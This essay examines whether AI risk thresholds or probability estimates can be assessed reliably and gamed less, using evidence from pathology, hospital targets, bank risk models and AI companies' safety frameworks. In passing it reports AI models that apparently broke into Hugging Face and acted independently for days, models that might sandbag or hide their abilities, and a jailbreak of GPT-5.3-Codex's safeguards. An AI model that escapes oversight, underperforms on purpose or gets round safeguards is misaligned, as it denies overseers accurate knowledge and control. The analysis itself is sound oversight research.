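Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, have studied their own disagreements more carefully than most professions. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared the diagnoses of 115 American pathologists with a reference diagnosis from three experts. Each pathologist examined 60 cases from a set of 240 and assigned each case to one of four categories. In order of severity, these are harmless tissue; atypia, or abnormal-looking but benign cells; ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which cancerous cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts; and invasive cancer.

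| Reference diagnosis | Share of readings that matched it |
|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% |
| Atypia | 48% |
| DCIS | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% |

Overall, Elmore and colleagues found that 5,194 of 6,900 readings (75.3%) matched the reference. Reporting only that figure would have hidden the excellent result for invasive cancer and the very poor one for atypia. The set contained more atypia and DCIS than pathologists normally see, so everyday agreement is probably higher than 75%.

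Mistakes in the middle categories also mattered for patients, because a woman whose atypia was diagnosed as DCIS could be treated for a cancer she didn't have. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label* reports that pathologists diagnosed atypia as DCIS 17.1% of the time, compared with 2.2% for benign tissue without atypia.

The boundary model explains part of this pattern. A category at the end of a scale has one boundary, and many cases lie far from it, but a middle category has a boundary on each side. If a middle category is two standard errors wide, a case at its exact centre is one standard error from each boundary, and an assessor will place even that case correctly only 68% of the time. OpenAI's High level is a middle category, with Critical above it and models that don't reach High below it, so assessors could disagree about a High model in both directions.

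*Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* describes how the three experts set the reference diagnoses. They first examined each slide separately, then discussed their differences at a shared microscope until they agreed. Before that discussion, all three had given the same diagnosis in only 75% of cases. Even when an expert panel agrees after discussion, another panel might still have reached a different verdict.

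*Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* reports that pathologists who saw the same breast tissue again months later repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS cases and only 53% of atypia cases. They matched the experts at similar rates, so much of the disagreement over atypia probably comes from the difficulty of the category, and less from differences between pathologists.

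### The same readers on a percentage and a level

The pathologists in the breast study didn't give a number, so the study can't show whether they would have agreed more on one. Lung cancer allows a direct comparison. Pathologists estimate what percentage of tumour cells carry a protein called PD-L1, and usually sort the estimate into one of three bands: below 1%, 1–49%, and 50% or more. Doctors use the result to help choose a treatment.

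In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, three pathologists scored 199 cases. Their percentages differed by only 8 points on average, but any two of them chose the same band just 75% of the time. Near the 1% boundary, a one-point difference can change the band. The review *Comparability of PD‐L1 immunohistochemistry assays for non‐small‐cell lung cancer* reports that many studies have found less agreement at the 1% boundary than at 50%.

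The six readers in *Comparing deep learning and pathologist quantification of cell-level PD-L1 expression* also looked more consistent on the percentage than on the three bands. Their intraclass correlation on the percentage was 0.85. This statistic measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between cases rather than from the readers. Their average kappa on the bands was 0.54. Both statistics have a maximum of 1, but they are calculated differently, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a meaningful difference in agreement.

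Some of the apparent advantage of numbers arises because sorting scores into bands can lower measured agreement even when the readers' opinions stay the same. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, two readers have an intraclass correlation of 0.85, and a single boundary divides the cases in half. The readers will then put 82% of cases on the same side, which gives a kappa of about 0.65. Agreement falls because a small difference between two scores counts as a full disagreement when they land on opposite sides of the boundary.

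For a patient near the boundary between two bands, a disagreement about the band matters more than the small difference in percentages, because the band affects the treatment. If the percentage were kept on record, the doctor would at least know that a second reading might change the band. In *The daily practice reality of PD-L1 (CD274) evaluation*, two pathologists scored the same cases twice. Each gave nearly the same percentages both times, with agreement of 0.98 and 0.95 on a measure similar to the intraclass correlation. Even so, each changed the band in about one case in six, and about a third of the cases they had first put in the middle band moved to the lowest one.

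A percentage doesn't guarantee agreement. *Interobserver Agreement of PD-L1/SP142 Immunohistochemistry and Tumor-Infiltrating Lymphocytes (TILs) in Distant Metastases* reports an intraclass correlation of only 0.30 between pathologists who gave a PD-L1 percentage for breast cancers that had spread to other organs. Some pairs agreed almost perfectly and others hardly at all, and asking for a finer answer can't help pathologists who see different things on the slide.

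These studies are also a better guide to test scores than to probabilities of catastrophe. Two readers who disagree about the number of stained cells on a slide can recount them, but people who disagree about the chance of an AI-enabled epidemic have nothing to count. The lung cancer results support publishing a model's actual score next to its capability level, which companies often do already. They are much weaker evidence that assessors would agree on the probability of harm.

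### What is known about AI assessors

No published study appears to have tested whether independent assessors, given the same evidence about an AI model, agree more when assigning one of a company's risk levels or when estimating the probability of harm. The available tests cover narrower tasks.

The most encouraging result comes from *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), which studied attacks on AI agents that make payments for their users. Eight experts from universities and industry rated 25 threats between them. They answered detailed questions about each threat instead of choosing a severity band, and the researchers calculated the band from the answers by formula, as CVSS does. Pairs of experts who rated the same threat ended up in the same band 92% of the time.

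The result also depends on the statistic used. One measure that gives credit for near misses came to 0.98, while Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance differently, came to 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98. The experts agreed well, but 25 threats are too few to measure that agreement precisely, and most threats in the wider catalogue fell below the High band. These results do not justify expecting the same 92% agreement on a judgment such as whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help.

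*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports weaker agreement between two assessors who rated the strength of security controls on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating in 60% of 30 cases and were within one level in 97%. The weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.58 or 0.73 depending on the weighting. The assessors disagreed most when a document described a control but they found no separate evidence that anyone enforced it. Assessors at AI companies face the same problem when they judge whether safeguards are sufficient, because they have to decide how far to trust a written description.

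People who grade safety frameworks have produced little data on their own consistency. When Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks, one researcher gave each initial score, two others reviewed it, and the team worked through disagreements until few were left. This is a sensible way to reach careful scores, but it can't show how often independent graders would agree, because nobody scored the frameworks a second time without seeing the first scores. The researchers accept that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) "is not always sharp".

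Stelling and colleagues' ranking also differed from other groups'. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. They attribute the difference to having looked only at commitments in the frameworks, while others included safety research and published test results. The comparison is therefore little evidence of whether graders with the same instructions would agree.

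*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes grades from A to F on seven criteria and predicts inconsistent results, especially in the middle grades. Elmore and colleagues found the same pattern for biopsies. The rubric suggests asking more than 20 experts to grade each framework and reporting how much their grades vary. This would provide the missing data, but the paper doesn't try it.

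### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has come closest to publishing several people's verdicts on one AI threshold. It asked employees who used its models heavily whether Claude Opus 4.5 had crossed the entry-level researcher threshold in Anthropic's earlier policy. None of the 18 people surveyed thought it had, according to the model's November 2025 system card, though two, with caveats, described it as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher.

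The same people differed much more when they gave a number. Their median estimate was that the model had raised their productivity by 100%, but the mean was 220%, so a few must have given far higher figures than the rest. Some of this spread probably reflects real differences, since people do different work. It still shows that people can all agree on a level while holding very different views of how useful a model is.

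In February 2026, Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees thought Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools built around it. Five of the 16 had at first answered that it probably could or already did. Anthropic then contacted them and found that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or were more pessimistic on reflection.

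Two employees picked at random would have disagreed about 46% of the time on the original answers and never on the revised ones. The follow-up may well have corrected real misunderstandings, which would mean that the threshold's wording had confused almost a third of the specialists. But if Anthropic questioned only the people who had said "yes", the number of "yes" answers could fall but not rise. It would have been fairer to question everyone, or to have someone who didn't know the original answers do the questioning.

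In April 2026, the system card for Mythos Preview reported a survey of 18 employees that included no follow-up conversations. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would have lowered these numbers. A yes-or-no question alone would have produced a nearly unanimous result, with one "yes" and 17 "no" answers, and hidden the fact that four employees put the model right at the boundary.

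None of these surveys measures agreement between independent evaluators. The employees worked for the company whose model they were judging, could discuss it with each other and had used it for different tasks.

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies committed to thresholds that can be checked: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached" (quoted in Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). That wording doesn't require two evaluators to reach the same verdict. Under the somewhat stricter grading rubric, descriptions should be complete enough for a third party to carry out the framework independently.

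A company could test this before its next release. It could give 20 assessors, some of them outsiders, the same evidence about a set of models. Before any discussion, each assessor would give a level, a probability with a range, and the reasons for both. Repeating the exercise a few months later would show how many assessors change their answers. The set should include several models close to a threshold, because almost any scale would look reliable if tested only on easy cases.

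## Do thresholds invite gaming more than probabilities do?

Assessors may disagree in good faith about whether a borderline model crosses a threshold, but the company that built it usually prefers one answer. Under OpenAI's framework, a model just below the High threshold can go on sale without major safeguards, while one just above it needs tighter security and protections against misuse. Threshold gaming means changing the measurement, the definition or the product to get the preferred classification. This can happen without anyone lying, because a team that double-checks only unwelcome results will bias its assessment towards that classification while believing that it is being careful.

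### Why people crowd around a line

Economists use the word "notch" for a point where a small change in a measure brings a large change in consequences. The American gas guzzler tax, which carmakers pay on cars with poor fuel economy, has several. A maker owes nothing on a car that gets 22.5 miles per gallon and $1,000 on one that gets 22.4. The tax rises in further steps to $7,700 for the least efficient cars.

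| Improvement in miles per gallon | Fuel saved over 100,000 miles | Tax saved |
|---|---|---|
| From 21.6 to 22.4 | About 165 gallons | $0 |
| From 22.4 to 22.5 | About 20 gallons | $1,000 |

The smaller improvement saves about an eighth as much fuel, but it is the only one that reduces the tax. *Car notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) found that carmakers precisely manipulated their ratings so that cars just qualified for better treatment. Carmakers did the same with the fuel economy labels that buyers see, where 29.5 rounds to 30 but 29.4 rounds to 29. They apparently found a better-looking number worth having even when it didn't affect the tax.

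Some of this gaming is harmless. If a maker fits better tyres to get past a threshold, the car does use slightly less fuel. But engineers waste effort by working on the cars nearest a threshold instead of those where they could save the most fuel.

English hospitals had more at stake and gamed their targets in worse ways. From 2001 the government gave each hospital and ambulance service an annual star rating that depended heavily on a few targets, and managers who missed them risked losing their jobs. One target, which dated from 1996, was for ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some services managed only 40%. After the government made the target a key part of the ratings, even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

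*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) gathers evidence on how far such improvements were real. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The number of responses fell gradually as times got longer in unaltered records, but spiked at eight minutes in altered ones. Services also disagreed about which emergency calls to count as life-threatening, with some putting fewer than 10% in that category and others more than 50%.

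Officially, emergency departments met their four-hour limit for 96% of patients in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had been out within four hours. Some hospitals left patients queuing in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time. The worst harm Bevan and Hood describe occurred at a large hospital that met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the targets didn't measure. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

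Yet the targets also seem to have helped patients. The National Audit Office found that the share of emergency patients who stayed more than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, and that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied. According to official figures, by March 2003 almost nobody waiting for a planned hospital admission in England had waited more than a year, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. The writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE (London School of Economics) account of Bevan's research, had "no doubt" that the approach cut waiting times. Bevan and Hood were less sure how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because nobody had systematically audited the data.

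The comparison within the United Kingdom also suggests that a threshold has little effect without consequences. Ambulance services in all four countries had the same eight-minute target, but only England built it into a public ranking (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*). Consequences give people a reason to improve and a reason to cheat, so a company that removed the consequences from its AI thresholds would remove both reasons.

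### What an AI company could do

An AI company writes the rule, chooses and runs the tests, and interprets the results, so it has more ways to influence the outcome than a carmaker does.

Gaming can start with the choice of tests. A developer can make a model more likely to stay below a dangerous-capability threshold by choosing hard tests, and make its safeguards more likely to pass by choosing easy ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for example, reports that a coding model succeeded in 10 of 11 older simulated attacks on computer networks but only two of the four that OpenAI had just added. It therefore scored 91% on the old set and 80% on the full one. If the pass mark had been 85%, OpenAI could have determined whether the model passed by choosing which set to use. There is no sign that OpenAI wanted to manipulate the result, since it judged the model to have passed.

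A company can also test less thoroughly. If a model has a 10% chance of completing an attack on each attempt, it will probably fail a test with one attempt, but it has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 (1 − 0.9¹⁶). OpenAI cautiously gave GPT-5.3-Codex 16 attempts at each network scenario and counted a single success as a pass. A company under pressure could allow fewer attempts, give the model worse tools or stop sooner, and could defend each decision as saving money. A model might also underperform of its own accord.

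If the result is still inconvenient, the company can reinterpret the threshold's wording or rewrite it. Outsiders can spot either more easily than a badly run test, because the old text is public. But companies also have good reasons to revise a threshold, and they tend to discover its flaws when a model first comes close to it. They also have the most to gain from changing it then, so the timing of a revision is weak evidence of gaming on its own.

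### How companies have changed their thresholds

OpenAI's first framework (2023) had four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI scored each model before and after safeguards and promised to release only models whose risk after safeguards was medium or lower. In April 2025 it replaced this system with the current High and Critical capability thresholds.

Merging low and medium changed little, because OpenAI could release a model at either level. Dropping the requirement that risk be medium or lower before release mattered more. OpenAI can now release a High model if it judges that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A strict company might make the same decisions under both rules, since both take safeguards into account. But outsiders could hold OpenAI to its published description of medium risk, and they have much less to check with "sufficiently minimise".

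OpenAI presented the update as a way to make its decisions more rigorous. In its announcement, it promised dedicated reports with more detail on how it would design safeguards and verify that they worked. These reports can hold far more information than a label, but the public sees only summaries, so the change probably helped the company's own reviewers more than it helped outsiders.

OpenAI also stopped testing for persuasion under the framework. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that its recent models had already reached medium for persuasion, one step below the level that would have blocked a release. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its usage policies and misuse investigations. A critic could say OpenAI stopped measuring the risk just before it could block a release. But the same update added categories for models that could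 copy themselves or conceal their abilities, which a company that only wanted fewer obstacles would be unlikely to do.

The clause on rivals is harder to defend as a technical improvement. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one, and that safety experts were split over the changes as a whole. Under its conditions, OpenAI would first confirm that real-world risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI reasons that holding back does little good once the danger is already available elsewhere. But the threshold now depends partly on the least careful developer, and every company with a similar clause can point to another company's release to justify its own.

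Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. It had already found its thresholds more ambiguous than it expected, and the confusion in its February staff survey suggests that its wording on automated research needed clarifying. But METR's August review suggests that Anthropic's models were also approaching the threshold while the company was revising it. Readers could have judged the revisions more easily if Anthropic had rated its latest model under both the old and new wording.

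Google's framework lets the company move an alert threshold if a model reaches it while still far from the critical level. This is reasonable, since people start to ignore an early warning that keeps going off too soon. But if Google raised the threshold each time a model reached it, the company might never prepare for the critical level. Google could reduce that risk by publishing each change and the evidence for it.

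The timing of OpenAI's current rewrite also looks suspicious, because the company announced it just after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold. OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that covers training as well as release. But it rated Astra Critical under the old text rather than waiting for easier wording.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The clearest dispute over whether a company followed its own threshold began on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but the model had passed all three of the company's warning tests. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. It scored 87% on the test OpenAI used to measure consistency, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%.

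OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High even though it could have found grounds for a lower rating. The outside tester Irregular reported that the model had solved none of the challenges in its benchmark of realistic, multi-stage attacks, and OpenAI considered its own three tests insufficient to prove that a model was High. A company intent on avoiding the label would probably have used this evidence, which OpenAI published.

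The dispute was about what the label required. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without some of the safeguards its framework requires at the High level. These safeguards apply when the company's own staff use a model on a large scale, and are meant to prevent it from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The allegation also carried legal risk, as Nolan (2026) explained in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The law, which took effect in January, requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and a violation could cost millions of dollars.

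OpenAI replied that it had complied because the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model combines High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods), which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. In the system card, OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every High model needed the safeguards. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and responded that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

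OpenAI's interpretation has a sensible rationale, since a model that can break into computers but loses track of its work after an hour would struggle to escape or sabotage research, even if it tried. OpenAI also disclosed the problem in the document it published with the model. But it clarified the rule only when the rule first applied, and the clarification removed a requirement. The Midas Project argued that even if the text was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

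OpenAI also used two different standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, but as below the threshold for long-range autonomy because it had no evidence that the model had reached it. Yet OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and expert judgement. It also wrote in the system card that the model's success in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. If OpenAI had applied its cybersecurity standard to autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards even under its own interpretation.

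OpenAI had at least been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, and it thought the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency to misbehave. But the monitoring reviewed sessions afterwards, so it could not stop harm as it happened, and OpenAI accepted that this was not adequate for a full report on internal safeguards.

No regulator has publicly settled the question. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked in February.

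The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that the models had apparently worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Several experts argued that the break-in met the definition of Critical, which would have obliged OpenAI to pause development.

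Johnston thought a plain reading of the definition supported them but saw room for dispute. The definition requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the break-in met this requirement if none of the flaws gave deep control of an operating system. When Nolan asked whether the models were Critical, OpenAI did not answer but said it was conducting a thorough review. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models, High.

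These events could mean that OpenAI read its rules in its own favour, or that it wrote them before it understood how models would develop. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI didn't specify in the text how severe the flaws must be, who decides what an ambiguous phrase means or which side bears the burden of proof. It could settle all of these points without estimating probabilities.

### Numbers can be shaded too

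A company that replaced its risk levels with probabilities would still need a rule for acting on them. A rule such as "Release the model if the chance of catastrophe is below 0.2%" is also a threshold, because the consequences change abruptly at that number. A company whose assessors estimate 0.21% will be as tempted to redo the assessment as one whose model scores just above a capability threshold.

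A probability estimate may also be easier to adjust than a test score. Suppose assessors multiply four inputs, such as the number of attackers and the failure rate of the safeguards, and get a 0.4% chance of catastrophe, which is too high for the model to pass. If they lower each input by a fifth, the result falls to 0.16% (0.4% × 0.8⁴), below the risk threshold. Experts often disagree about such inputs by much more than a fifth, so an outsider would struggle to show that any of the four was wrong.

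The best evidence that this happens comes from banks. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, so that losses don't fall on depositors or taxpayers. The old rules sorted loans into a few broad categories with a fixed requirement for each. From 2007, large German banks could instead estimate each borrower's chance of default with their own models, and a higher estimate meant the bank needed more capital. Capital is expensive, so banks had a reason to prefer low estimates.

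*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) separates the effect of this incentive from honest error by using the fact that the banks switched over gradually. Two banks could be estimating the same company's chance of defaulting within a year at a time when only one bank's estimate determined its capital requirement. Estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they determined the requirement, which reduced the requirement on a typical loan by 12.5% to 17.5%.

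Behn and colleagues calculated that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than they had to hold on these loans, if the requirement had followed actual default rates. The same banks did not show this downward bias on loans where the estimates had no effect on capital. They also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than they reported.

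This may not have been deliberate fraud. The banks did not significantly lower their estimates when they moved an existing loan to the new system. The gap was larger for loans they made after the reform, and widest where the rules gave them the most discretion. A bank can get this result by building a model that leaves out bad news about a borrower, without anyone changing a figure by hand. Behn and colleagues think the most natural conclusion is that the banks "optimised" their requirements, but accept that other explanations are possible.

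The study is especially relevant because the capital requirement had no thresholds. It rose smoothly with the estimated risk, so a bank gained a little from any small reduction in its estimate, rather than mainly when it was close to a threshold. Behn and colleagues cite a theory by Goel and Thakor that coarse ratings can be better than precise ones when people have a reason to manipulate what they report. With three broad categories, lowering an estimate by a quarter usually doesn't change a loan's category, and a lie large enough to change it is easier to spot.

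Understated risk estimates would be harder to detect at AI companies than at banks. Behn and colleagues could compare banks' estimates with the outcomes of many loans, some of which defaulted. The median estimate was 0.38%. To detect that a bank had understated a default rate of that size by a quarter, a researcher would need a year of records on about 15,000 independent loans. An AI company that releases ten models a year could understate the chance of a catastrophe by a quarter, or even by a factor of ten, and go decades without an event that exposes the error.

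This is a strong argument against replacing capability tests with probabilities of harm. Testers with access to the model can repeat a capability test, but they can't repeat an estimate of how many people will attempt an attack. It is a weaker argument for leaving release decisions as they are, because those depend on both capability tests and phrases such as "sufficiently minimise", which a company can interpret more loosely without changing any input that an outsider could see. A company can manipulate a published calculation more easily than a test score, but less easily than a phrase like this.

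### What would make gaming harder

A company could phase in safeguards instead of requiring them all at one threshold. Suppose the safeguards cost $100 million in total. With a single threshold, a company whose model scores just above it can save $100 million by nudging the score down. With ten steps of $10 million each, a nudge saves only $10 million, but models will be close to a step ten times as often, so the average gain from nudging is the same. However, if the chance of exposure makes a nudge cost the company $20 million on average, nudging is profitable at the single threshold but not at any of the ten steps.

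Phasing in consequences works best for measures that can vary by degree, such as monitoring or the number of customers with access, but a company can't partly train a model to avoid a Critical rating. The German banks' example also shows that gradual consequences don't prevent small distortions of an estimate when those distortions are unlikely to be exposed.

Safety margins deal with small distortions more directly. If a company can understate a test score by ten points without anyone noticing, it could set the line 20 points below the level it considers dangerous. OpenAI did something similar when it applied High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex based on warning tests. But a margin only helps while people treat the line as binding. Once staff start to argue that a model is over the line but not really dangerous, they have moved the line up to the dangerous level and lost the margin.

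Outside assessors help if they examine the evidence and not just the method. German supervisors had to approve each bank's risk model before the bank could use it, but the banks still understated their risks. In England, auditors spot-checked 41 hospital organisations and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. In AI, the UK's AI Security Institute needed only about ten hours to develop a general method of getting round GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity safeguards. The method worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests when the testers could retry up to 200 times. OpenAI disclosed the result but also decided what it meant for the release, and an assessor with no say in that decision can expose gaming but can't prevent it.

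Fixing the tests in advance would stop a company from choosing a convenient set after seeing the results. OpenAI has repeatedly added scenarios to its network test because the old ones become too easy for newer models. It also ran the new scenarios on GPT-5.2-Codex, so readers could compare the two models on the same set. But if a company knows exactly what the test will contain, it can prepare the model for the test or filter the relevant knowledge out of the training data while leaving similar dangers untouched.

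Bevan and Hood recommend some unpredictability to limit gaming. They compare it to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on or what speed will trigger them. An outside body could do the same for AI by publishing the kinds of task it will use and the pass mark, drawing the actual tasks at random from a secret pool, and releasing them afterwards. The company then couldn't choose the tasks or train for them, and others could check that the test was fair.

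A company can still rewrite the rule. California's law allows a developer to change its framework as long as it doesn't violate the version in force or mislead people about it. A simple remedy would be to apply new wording only to the next model and publish the current model's rating under both versions. OpenAI would then have had to admit that GPT-5.3-Codex needed additional safeguards under one reading but not the other, and either provide them or explain their absence.

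Companies would have less control over their thresholds if they all used the same ones. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for common safety standards. Under a common standard, no company could redefine a term by itself on the day of a launch, and there would be less need for a clause about less careful rivals. Companies could still lobby together for a lenient threshold, so someone other than the developers would have to approve changes to it.

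## Can these probabilities be estimated well enough to use?

A company could estimate risks honestly and still get them badly wrong. Forecasters usually look for such errors by checking calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on about 30 of them, those forecasts are well calibrated. If it rains on 60, the forecaster can see the error and correct it. Nobody can check forecasts of an AI catastrophe this way because no such catastrophe has happened.

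### What a quiet record can show

Years without a catastrophe are still some evidence about the risk. The earlier figure of 30,000 catastrophe-free years to show a yearly risk below 1 in 10,000 comes from a statistical rule. If the chance of a catastrophe is p every year and the years are independent, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians treat 3/n as the 95% upper limit on the yearly risk. Even showing that the risk was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years, and AI models and attackers' methods would have to stay comparable throughout.

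A short record can't settle a dispute between assessors. Suppose one puts the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year and another at 1%. The first estimate implies about a 99% chance of a decade without one, and the second about 90%. If no catastrophe occurs in that decade, both assessors can say they expected that, although their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

### Building an estimate from its parts

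Assessors therefore estimate the probability of each step in a scenario from tests, past incidents or expert judgement, and combine the results, as SaferAI recommends.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues, many of whom work at SaferAI, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). In the scenario they document most fully, a gang of about ten criminals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its internet-facing software. The gang steals the company's data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

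They first estimated the yearly damage without any help from AI, using four inputs:

- **Number of gangs: 10.** They assumed that about 200 ten-person gangs rent ransomware from its developers. They then estimated that 40% of these attack companies of this size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of the remainder break in through a software flaw.
- **Attacks per gang: 200 a year.** The gang's working hours suggested 150 and records of past attacks suggested 350. A guess about how often a gang needs to be paid to stay motivated suggested 400.
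- **Chance of success: 6.4%.** An attack has nine uncertain steps. For example, the gang has a 60% chance of getting in, then a 50% chance of running its malicious code, then a 70% chance of gaining an administrator's powers. The 6.4% is the product of all nine.
- **Damage per successful attack: about $0.8 million.** Most of this is the cost of recovery. The average ransom is $165,000, counting the 70% of victims who pay nothing.

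The total is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

Ransomware is common enough that a model of it can be roughly checked against real payments. Murray and colleagues calculated that if all ransomware criminals earned as much per person as the gangs in their model, they would collect about $600 million a year. A company that tracks cryptocurrency payments counted $813 million in ransoms in 2024. This is encouraging, but the check covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the damage. Many other combinations of inputs would also give a similar total.

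Because the calculation is public, readers can also check it for weak assumptions. Murray and colleagues assume that 40% of ransomware gangs both steal and encrypt data. That may be too low, since they cite several sources that found data theft in more than 80% of ransomware cases. If the true share were 80%, the total would double. They also estimate 350 attacks by assuming that about 10% succeed, but the probabilities they give for the steps of an attack multiply to 6.4%. With that success rate, the same records would imply about 550 attacks.

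### Adding AI to the model

Next, Murray and colleagues asked how each input would change if the criminals had an AI model that could solve particular tasks on two cybersecurity benchmarks. Nine of the 43 security experts they invited took part. The experts gave their estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. For this one scenario, each expert had to make about 50 estimates, with a range and reasons for each.

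That was too slow to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the researchers used simulated experts instead. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different professional backgrounds and asked for an estimate from each. They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, with these results:

| | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
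| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attacks per gang a year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Total damage a year | $102 million | $103 million ($9 million–$1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–$2.9 billion) |

Each cell gives the most likely value, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets. For the AI of October 2025, the 95th percentile for total damage is about 200 times the 5th.

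The first two totals are almost equal, but they are different kinds of estimate, so they don't show that AI made no difference. The $102 million comes from multiplying single best guesses. The $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, which the researchers produced by drawing 100,000 random combinations of the inputs. When they compared averages instead, AI raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, including this one.

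The human experts expected much larger increases in total damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger. The two groups mostly agreed on the chance of completing each step, with an average gap within 6%. They disagreed mainly about quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of gangs. Some human answers also look like mistakes. One expert ignored the starting value and gave a figure three times lower, and another gave the same estimate however difficult the benchmark task was.

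Such differences matter because errors multiply. If each of four inputs is too low by a factor of two, the final estimate is too low by a factor of 16. If the errors are independent, some cancel and the estimate is typically wrong by a factor of about four. But the errors may well be related, since an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that ten inputs have 45 possible pairwise relationships, and that most current risk models treat the inputs as independent.

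Murray and colleagues left out factors that would lower the estimate, such as safeguards on the AI and better defences by its targets. They also left out entirely new kinds of attack, which would raise the total risk. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet. A model of an AI-enabled epidemic would have fewer records to draw on and depend far more on judgement.

### Asking people who forecast

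For biological risk, the most direct approach so far has been to ask experts for the final probability. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The participants estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

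The median expert put this at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. That is an increase of 1.2 percentage points, or at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, which announced the results, the experts expected the risk to fall back close to the baseline if AI companies protected their models and suppliers had to screen orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. It also reported that models had already reached some of the abilities in question, so someone who trusts these forecasts should put the current risk without safeguards above 0.3%.

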